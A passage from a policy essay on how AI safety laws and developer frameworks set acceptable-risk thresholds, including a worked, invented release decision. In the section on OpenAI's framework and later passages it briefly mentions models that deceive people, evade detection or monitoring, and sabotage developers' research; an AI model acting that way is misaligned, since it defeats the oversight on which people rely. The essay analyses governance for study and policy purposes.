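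- **A baseline without AI.** The definition leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model the law covers. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot, which avoids the drifting baseline in the EU's security exemption.
- **Size of model and company.** A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have to write a framework.

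A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. A drafter could close this gap by requiring publication before the new threshold applies.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration and set up an enforcement team. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers generally may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so the hard condition for operating is a paperwork requirement.

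### Where the standards leave the decision

New York's law also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and so does California's, according to CalMatters. Those standards don't set an acceptable level of risk.

NIST, the US standards institute, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST expects organisations to determine and document their tolerance but doesn't prescribe it. It also says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage those risks. Risk tolerance is a sensible idea for a company risking its own money, but a strange basis for decisions about an epidemic, because most of the people bearing that risk don't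 share the company's objectives.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write the safety parts of technical standards, defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context, based on society's current values. A developer's own appetite for risk wouldn't be enough to meet this definition, but the guide gives no figure, and someone still has to work out what society accepts. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation itself to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

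China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, grades risks by how capable a system is and by where and how widely people use it. Considering scale is useful, but the grades rank risks without giving the probability of a given harm.

### How OpenAI answers the duty

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Californian law and the EU Code. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each except manipulation. The loss-of-control tiers, for example, range from deceiving people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios, to reliably evading several methods of detection, to a level of stealth that monitoring can't rule out.

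OpenAI's published document doesn't meet the Code's requirements for harmful manipulation. Manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code specifically names, and Measure 4.1 doesn't let signatories replace tiers with other criteria for those risks. OpenAI has no table of tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand, which may well be right, because the damage depends on who runs the campaign and whom it reaches. The public document is a summary, so the AI Office may have received more detail.

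Tier 3, the highest cyber tier, closely matches the Critical threshold that OpenAI couldn't rule out for Astra in August 2026. As part of its safety margin, OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so if OpenAI treats a model as Tier 3, it would have to describe a fourth tier. That would at least force it to decide what it would consider too dangerous even with its best safeguards.

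OpenAI's severity figure also differs from the state laws because it covers only deaths (more than 50), while California and New York count serious injuries too. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 500 would meet the legal definition but fall below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI can still count such an attack because it introduces the figure with "including", but a developer would do better to copy the statute exactly.

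Like the *Preparedness Framework*, the document requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example of how much this leaves to judgement. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. The decision may have been reasonable, but nobody could have predicted it from the framework.

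### What regulators gain and lose by leaving the level open

Regulators mainly gain speed by letting developers define acceptable risk. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for high-risk AI standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and a European Parliament briefing lists only one finished standard by October 2026, on quality management. The Code of Practice was ready in July 2025, probably in part because its drafters didn't have to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

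When the law leaves the acceptable level of risk open, developers can also change their tests and tiers without waiting for a legislature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Martino Lena wants much closer scrutiny of developers' judgements but still thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards.

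This makes results hard to compare across developers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. Even small choices in method can change whether a model exceeds a threshold. Martino Lena points out that when Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 40 and fails 30. A developer that counts refusals as successes would score the model at 70%, above the threshold, while one that counts them as failures would score it at 30%.

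Enforcement is also harder, even though the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

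It can be hard to decide whether a developer has breached its own commitment. Suppose one company promises to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 and then estimates it at 1 in 50,000, which is plainly a breach. A second company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, estimates it at 1 in 1,000 and calls that sufficient. Its estimated risk is 50 times as high as the first company's, but a regulator would have a much harder time proving a violation. A law that enforces whatever developers write therefore gives them a reason to write vague commitments.

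The EU is better placed than the states to act against lax thresholds, because signatories to its Code of Practice must justify why their criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge a weak justification. New York's provisions on frameworks and public statements focus on whether a developer follows its framework and describes it honestly, so a developer could satisfy both with a very lax threshold.

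Lawmakers could reduce this problem without choosing the number. California and New York have already defined the size of a catastrophe, so they could require each developer to state the highest yearly probability of such an event that it would accept from its models, and explain why. Developers' risk estimates would still be rough, but their stated limits would be in the same unit. A developer willing to accept 1 in 1,000 would then have to defend that figure next to a competitor's 1 in 100,000.

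## Keeping the criterion honest

Current laws mostly leave it to developers to write the criterion, estimate the risk and compare the two. A developer with a model ready for release has a reason to skew each step toward release, and can often do so without lying.

### Getting under a numerical limit

The simplest way to meet a numerical limit is to estimate low. When the estimate is the product of many probabilities, lowering each one slightly can be enough. Suppose an attack has nine steps, like the ransomware attack described earlier, and a developer's honest estimate of the risk is 2 in 10,000 a year against a limit of 1 in 10,000. If its staff lower each of the nine probabilities by a tenth, the estimate falls by about 61%, to roughly 0.8 in 10,000, and the model passes. A 60% chance of breaking in becomes 54%, a change that is hard to call dishonest when the plausible range runs from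 25% to 90%.

An outsider can't detect the shading at any single step, but can look for a pattern across steps. If independent experts estimate the same nine probabilities, an unbiased developer's estimates should fall below the expert median about half the time. If errors at different steps are unrelated, all nine would fall below it only about once in 500 cases. But people who are generally optimistic about safety make related errors, so the pattern is evidence of bias, though not necessarily of bad faith.

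A developer can also meet a limit by narrowing the categories it applies to. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 for each kind of attack, a model that adds 3 in 100,000 to the chance of a biological attack fails. But if the developer splits biological attacks into five categories by pathogen, each might come to 0.6 in 100,000 and pass. The warning sign is a growing list of scenarios with no published total.

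Choosing a convenient baseline works in a similar way. If 2% of novices complete a dangerous task with only the internet, 5% with a rival's model and 6% with the new one, the new model adds four percentage points compared with the internet alone, or one compared with the rival's model. Readers can see the effect of that choice only if the developer publishes all three success rates.

### Getting past a tolerability judgement

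Under a tolerability criterion, a developer that wants to avoid a safeguard can exaggerate its cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on the computing involved, that would be $200 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the monitoring if it prevented at least $20 million of harm a year. If the developer also counted $600 million in sales lost through slower releases, that threshold would rise to $80 million.

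The regulator can check the first cost against bills, but the second is a guess. Even so, the cost of a safeguard becomes clearer once somebody installs it, whereas nobody can observe the catastrophes it prevented. A regulator could therefore require developers to record their forecasts. A year later, it could compare them with actual spending and trust a developer's next forecast less if the last one was far too high.

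Bundling is harder to spot. Suppose one safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm, while another costs $200 million and prevents $1 million. The first is clearly worth adopting, but a developer that presents the two as a single package can say that it costs $201 million to prevent $6 million of harm, a ratio of 33.5, and reject both. Reviewers should ask for the cost and effect of each safeguard separately.

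Developers can easily overstate benefits by counting everything a model will ever do as a benefit of release. If a model is worth $8 billion a year to society and a safeguard would delay it by three months, the delay loses about $2 billion of benefit. The developer should weigh that loss against the reduction in risk. If the developer counted the model's whole value instead, almost any safeguard would appear to sacrifice major benefits such as medical progress.

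### Changing the standard after the result

In April 2025, OpenAI put off specifying safeguards for its Critical level and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. Eleven days later, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold.

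OpenAI was therefore revising its rules with a particular model in mind. It had just learned a good deal about that model's dangers, and ignoring the evidence would have been worse. But a company that decides this late what counts as adequate already knows which answer will let it continue.

Other developers have removed details from their frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them for this reason. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of what would meet one threshold, but the next version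 referred only to "historical rates". SaferAI found no clear justification for such changes.

Anthropic also revised its thresholds several times in 2026. Frequent changes are a reason for suspicion, but Anthropic keeps a dated log that explains them, so outsiders can at least check whether each revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach.

### How little the frameworks specify

If a criterion is loose from the start, a developer doesn't need to weaken it later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks, as of December 2025, against 65 criteria drawn mostly from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

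The companies did worse at defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. Several described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and Meta did this fairly well, but none combined a severity with a probability. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance.

A framework that combined the best wording from all twelve frameworks would score 54% overall but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. SaferAI suggests that the necessary methods may not exist yet. Their absence would excuse poor estimates, but not the failure to state a limit.

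SaferAI scored companies on what they promise in their documents, so a careful company with a brief framework could score badly, and a company that breaks detailed promises could score well. It gave credit for having a threshold even if the threshold was too lax. It assessed Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 redesign. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

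The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' policies with the EU Code's requirement for measurable criteria. It found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The others mostly described their standards for safeguards in words. Anthropic, for example, required its safeguards to be robust to persistent misuse but gave no measurable level of performance. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same complaint about OpenAI, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

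xAI did give numbers. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass. The Future of Life Institute points out that xAI didn't link these figures to any specific threat or safeguard, so meeting them says little about the risk.

The two evaluations disagree about Meta's framework. SaferAI gave it 75% for describing how tightly Meta would secure models at each capability level, while the Future of Life Institute found no safeguard standards matched to its thresholds. If two specialist organisations can read the same framework so differently, a regulator would struggle to prove that Meta had broken it.

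### Relaxing safeguards because rivals have

Some developers reserve the right to lower their safeguards if competitors don't match them. The argument is that one company holding back may do little to reduce the total risk. Suppose five developers each add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 in 1,000. If one withdraws its model and its users don't switch to another, the total falls to about 4 in 1,000. If they do switch, the total may hardly fall, and it could rise if the other developers have weaker safeguards. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research.

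The argument is strongest for misuse, because attackers can switch models. It is weaker for dangers inside the company, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research, because pausing would remove that danger at the company that paused without automatically increasing it at rivals.

Anthropic's exception has grown over time. GovAI recounts that the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead started from a lower level of commitment and promised more in certain situations:

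- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

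These promises leave out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic also put the burden of proof on opposite sides. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable safeguards before it relaxes its own, so it must keep them if it is unsure. Anthropic's first two promises apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Companies rarely know much about each other's safeguards, so OpenAI's arrangement is the better model for drafters.

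The main objection is that every company can use another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. Imagine that most developers stop 99% of attempts at misuse and one careless company stops 90%. If a clause required only that developers stay more protective than the careless company, all the others could drop to 91%. The share of attempts that get through at those companies would rise from 1% to 9%. OpenAI's clause also requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, but each company would judge its own change, and each of ten companies could say that its contribution was small.

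Meta's wording has a related problem. Its strictest threshold applies when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, the threshold would no longer apply to later models once one company's model could do this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Both concerns are real, so a clause of this kind needs a minimum standard that stays the same whatever competitors do.

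A developer that counts only the risk its model adds beyond rivals' models should count benefits the same way. If a competitor's model already poses most of the danger, it probably also provides most of the medical advice and coding help. Anthropic goes some way towards this. When it decides to proceed despite high industry-wide risk partly because of how it compares with competitors, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what benefits justify continuing. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

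A rule that binds every developer would remove most of the excuse. GovAI thinks Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. OpenAI has made a similar argument about the disadvantage of holding back alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its call for common thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it, and competitors could still agree on a threshold that doesn't inconvenience any of them.

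### What experts want

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay under a risk threshold | 1.44 |
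| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| State bodies should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 0.89 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements the experts rated, the one supporting outside verification had the highest average agreement, and the one leaving thresholds to companies alone had the lowest. The statement that thresholds should be numerical had the largest neutral share, with 32.2% neither agreeing nor disagreeing, though the average leaned slightly towards agreement. These experts seem to have cared more about whether somebody else could check a threshold than about whether it was numerical.

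The sample was small and far from random. The organisers invited 379 people, 268 of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and only 116 of the 166 participants finished. Almost half of those who gave a location were in the United States or Britain. The questions also largely presupposed thresholds, which may have made thresholds seem desirable. "Verifiable" is easy to support in the abstract, but when asked whether companies should notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold, participants from the private sector averaged 0.5 and everyone else averaged 1.33.

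### What each remedy can catch

If a developer publishes its criterion in advance, others can see whether it changes the standard after getting a result, but this doesn't stop it from underestimating the risk. Publication also works only if the published version applies to the model in question. A drafter could require developers to judge each model by the version in force when its testing began and, if they have since revised it, to publish the result under both versions. A developer whose model failed the old version could still argue that the new one is better, but it would have to disclose the failure.

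Having different groups estimate each step makes it harder to shade the estimates toward a desired result. One group might estimate how many people would attempt an attack, another how much the model would help them in the laboratory, and a third how often safeguards would fail. If none of them knows the limit or the other groups' figures, no group can tell which estimate would keep the model within the limit. Each group still has to know the assumptions behind the earlier steps, because the probabilities depend on one another. The method also misses any route to harm that the developer left off the list.

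Outside reviewers can find such gaps, along with weak arguments, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. How useful reviewers are depends on who chooses them, what they see and whether they can publish. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's evaluation had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Under its full review process, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they may publish their disagreements as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

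However, Anthropic has to use this process only for heavily redacted reports on models past its automated research threshold, or when the Trust asks for a review. Its yearly compliance review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI commits to outside testing only if it decides that a release warrants testing and good testers are available. A company is least likely to request a review when it expects an unfavorable result, so a drafter should tie reviews to a date or a capability level.

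A regulator that makes its own estimate doesn't have to rely on the developer's choice of evidence, and can use the same method for every company. It can test a single input and put the result into the developer's risk model instead of rebuilding the whole model. If a developer says its safeguards stop 99% of attacks and the regulator's testers find they stop 97%, three times as many attacks get through as the developer claimed. But the regulator's estimates will also be rough, so they are better for exposing large errors than for settling close cases.

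The last remedy is to require developers to report when a model crosses a threshold or when they can't rule out that it has. The report itself should carry no penalty, so that companies have less reason to delay it. Employees need a protected way to report a crossing that managers haven't disclosed. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but those reports stay inside the company unless it decides to publish them. With a legal duty and good records, a regulator could establish a breach by comparing the date the developer received the test result with the date it gave notice.

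## One release decision worked through under three rules

People who agree on all the evidence about a model can still disagree about whether to release it, because the decision also depends on which rule they apply and how they combine experts' estimates. The case below and all its figures are invented.

A developer wants to release a model that may help criminals shut down a regional power grid in winter. A shutdown would kill 1,000 people. Three outside experts estimate how much the release would add to the yearly probability of a shutdown. Their estimates are 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The developer could check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's hacking abilities and monitor their use. This safeguard would cost $2 million a year and remove 90% of the risk. In tests, the model completes a simulated attack on a grid's control system in 60 of 100 attempts.

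### Under a limit of 1 in 10,000

The first rule forbids a release that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of the disaster. It doesn't specify how to combine the three estimates, and there are at least three common ways to do it:

- the arithmetic mean (add them and divide by three) is 3.4 in 10,000
- the geometric mean (multiply them and take the cube root) is about 2 in 100,000
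- the median (take the middle one) is 1 in 100,000

The risk is more than three times the limit under the arithmetic mean, so the developer has to reduce it or cancel the release. Either of the other two rules allows the developer to release the model without any safeguard.

The third expert accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean, which would still be 3.3 in 10,000 if the other two had both said zero. Any one of the three can therefore put the release over the limit by giving an estimate above 3 in 10,000. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low estimates instead. It would have fallen tenfold if the first expert had said 1 in a billion rather than 1 in a million, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. A developer that wanted to pass would need only one expert who gave an extremely low estimate. The median ignores how far away the extremes are, so it would stay at 1 in 100,000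 even if the third expert said 1 in 10.

For a decision about a rare disaster, the arithmetic mean is usually the best of the three, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability. The experts' estimates imply 0.001, 0.01 and 1 expected death a year. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected number is the arithmetic mean of these, about 0.34. The geometric mean gives about 0.02, which is too low by a factor of about 16.

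But "equally likely to be right" is a large assumption. Suppose a reviewer gives the third expert a smaller chance of being right and divides the rest equally between the other two. The combined estimate passes the limit once the third expert's chance reaches about 9.5%. The panel could more usefully argue about how likely the third expert is to be right than about which average to take.

US nuclear regulation provides a partial precedent for using the mean. When a nuclear operator asks to change the conditions of its licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean values with its numerical guidelines. Those means come from uncertain inputs to a model of one plant, such as how often a pump fails, whereas the three experts may disagree about how an attack would work. For disagreements of that kind, NRC expects the operator to show that reasonable alternative assumptions wouldn't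 significantly change the result. An alternative counts as reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the operator's own assumption. By that standard, the developer would have to show that the third expert's reasoning was weaker, and couldn't dismiss it just because the other two experts disagreed.

### Under ALARP

The second rule requires the safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. We assume a value of $10 million for each death prevented and a disproportion factor of 10, near the strict end of what HSE has suggested.

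A disaster that kills 1,000 people does $10 billion of harm at this value. If p is the yearly probability, the safeguard prevents

0.9 × p × $10 billion

of harm a year.

| Estimate used | Harm prevented per year | Cost ÷ harm prevented | Result with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $3.0 million | 0.7 | Required |
| Geometric mean | $194,000 | 10.3 | Borderline |
| Median | $90,000 | 22 | Not required |

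The safeguard is required only if the probability is at least about 1 in 45,000. The geometric mean of the experts' estimates is about 1 in 46,000, so the developer would not need the safeguard, but a difference that small is meaningless when the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

Small choices elsewhere in the calculation can reverse a result like this. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* counts injuries as well as deaths, and in its example of a chemical plant explosion, the injuries add almost 40% to the value of the deaths prevented. The same proportion here would reduce the ratio from 10.3 to 7.4, and the developer would have to add the safeguard. The developer also can't count the inconvenience to legitimate users, because HSE allows only costs that fall on the company.

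A lower disproportion factor would help the developer. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Any one person's chance of dying in the grid failure is tiny, which suggests a factor of 2, though HSE also thinks the judgement should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, which would favour a higher one. With a factor of 2, the developer would have to add the safeguard only if it used the arithmetic mean.

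The developer might also argue that some of the criminals it blocks will use another company's model. HSE does subtract from a safeguard's benefit the risk it moves onto other people, as when a ventilation fan blows fumes out of a workshop and into the street. If half the risk removed reappeared elsewhere, the ratios would double. The ratio at the arithmetic mean would then be 1.3, still far below 10.

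Even a ratio of 22 wouldn't be a convincing reason to omit the safeguard. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. A ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than the uncertainty is not compelling evidence against a safeguard, unless the analysis already uses the extreme value. Here the ratio is only 2.2 times the disproportion factor of 10. The third expert's estimate is 100 times the median, so the ratio at the median would have to be above 1,000 to allow for that much uncertainty.

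The reviewer's question about the third expert has a clearer answer under ALARP. If the other two again share the remaining chance equally, the safeguard is worth requiring if the third expert has at least about a 1.7% chance of being right. Someone who gave the third expert a 5% chance would find the release within the numerical limit and still require the safeguard.

The developer can't use any of these calculations to refuse the safeguard if comparable developers already use it and the regulator recognises it as good practice. HSE doesn't let a company use cost-benefit analysis to argue against relevant good practice unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. The developer would have to add the safeguard, or something as good, whether the ratio was 0.7 or 22. If there were no such practice, the developer would still have to decide how to combine the estimates.

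### Under a capability threshold

The third rule requires the safeguard for any model that completes the simulated attack in at least 50 of 100 attempts. This model succeeded in 60, so the developer has to add the safeguard. Nobody needs to combine the experts' estimates, and their disagreement can't delay the decision.

The decision under this rule would be the same if all three experts had said 1 in a billion. If the first expert is right, the developer is spending $2 million a year to prevent $9,000 of harm, a ratio of 222. Overspending like this may be acceptable for a rule that people can apply quickly, but it is hard to defend when the safeguard is much more expensive.

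The threshold also doesn't establish whether the safeguard is good enough. With the safeguard in place, the remaining risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, depending on which expert is right, and the rule would allow the release either way. Under the same rule, a model that completed 49 attempts would need no safeguard.

### A combined rule

Koessler and colleagues point out that a drafter can stack numerical thresholds and put other kinds of criterion between them. US nuclear regulation already combines numbers with judgement. When an operator's proposed change would increase the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, NRC applies these guidelines:

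| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The NRC calls the lines between these regions "intentionally blurry". It reviews a request more intensively as the result approaches a line, and also considers safety margins and backup layers of protection. But only the regulator has this discretion. An operator that approves its own changes can't treat the guidelines as met when its figures exceed them. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so a combined rule for them needs a firm limit.

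For the invented case, such a rule might read as follows:

1. **Working trigger.** If a model completes the simulated attack in at least 50 of 100 attempts, or the developer can't rule out that it would, the developer must add the listed safeguards and have three outside experts estimate the risk before release.
2. **Upper limit.** The developer may not release the model if the added yearly probability, with safeguards in place, is above 1 in 10,000. The estimate is the arithmetic mean of the experts' figures.
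3. **Duty below the limit.** The developer must follow recognised good practice and add any further safeguard unless it costs more than ten times the harm it would prevent.
4. **Default when experts disagree.** If the highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, the developer must use the highest in steps 2 and 3. An independent reviewer may exclude that estimate if its reasoning is weaker than the others'.

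The default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the lower figures. NRC describes a similar practice for sorting a plant's components by importance to safety, where a component generally counts as highly important unless compelling evidence shows that it isn't.

In the invented case, the model completed 60 attempts, so the developer adds the $2 million safeguard and convenes the experts. With the safeguard, their estimates fall to 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The highest is still 1,000 times the lowest, so the developer has to use 1 in 10,000. That is exactly at the limit, so the release may go ahead. The developer could not release the model if the safeguard removed 89% of the risk instead of 90%.

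The developer must still look for ways to reduce the risk further. Suppose a second safeguard would halve the remaining risk for $3 million a year. At the highest estimate, 1 in 10,000, it would prevent $500,000 of harm a year. The ratio of cost to benefit is 6, so the developer has to add it. With both safeguards, the highest estimate falls to 1 in 20,000, half the limit. If the rule had used the arithmetic mean of the estimates, the ratio would have been about 18 and the developer could have declined.

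The developer will object that one expert's estimate is costing it an extra $3 million a year, and the developer may be right. The reviewer might find, for example, that the third expert assumed criminals could reach parts of the grid that aren't connected to any outside network. Without that estimate, the developer can use the mean of the other two, because they differ by a factor of only 10, and the second safeguard's ratio rises above 1,000. The rule works only if the reviewer is competent and doesn't depend on the developer for future work.

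Whether the estimates span a factor of 100 also depends on the size of the panel, because adding experts can widen the gap between the highest and lowest estimates but never narrow it. Even the quartiles of Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasts were a factor of 200 apart. A panel that size would almost always trigger the default and leave the developer with the most extreme estimate. A drafter should therefore fix the number of experts or, for a large panel, compare the quartiles instead.

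### Where the combined rule fails

Suppose the model had succeeded 30 times in the test instead of 60, with everything else unchanged. If the experts think the risk is proportional to the model's success rate, each would halve their original estimate. Without safeguards, the arithmetic mean would then be 1.7 in 10,000, which is still over the limit, and the highest estimate would be five times the limit.

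But the limit, the duty to reduce risk and the default never take effect, because all three depend on a trigger that is set too high. Thirty successes in 100 attempts is well below the 50% trigger, and 100 attempts are enough to rule out a true success rate that high with reasonable confidence. So the developer releases the model without adding safeguards or convening experts.

The drafter could correct it by working backwards from the limit, as in the earlier epidemic example. If 60 successes correspond to a mean of 3.4 in 10,000, the risk reaches the limit of 1 in 10,000 at about 18 successes, or at six if only the third expert's estimate is used. The experts therefore have to meet when the developer sets the trigger, before anyone tests the model. They should meet again at fixed intervals, whatever the tests show, in case the number of attackers has changed.

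### A checklist for any trigger

A reader can put these questions to any framework, whether its trigger is a number, a test result or a phrase:

- Which harm does it cover, over what period, and does it measure the risk before or after safeguards?
- Could two outsiders with the same evidence disagree about whether the developer has crossed it?
- If it relies on estimates, how does the developer combine them, and did it choose the method before seeing them?
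- What happens if the tests are inconclusive or the experts are far apart?
- What exactly must the developer do once it crosses the trigger, and by when?
- Does the developer have to keep reducing a risk that is already below the line?
- If the main test misses a danger, what else would make the developer look again?
- Who outside the company sees the result, and can they stop the release?
- If the developer changes the trigger, does the old version still apply to models it has already begun testing?
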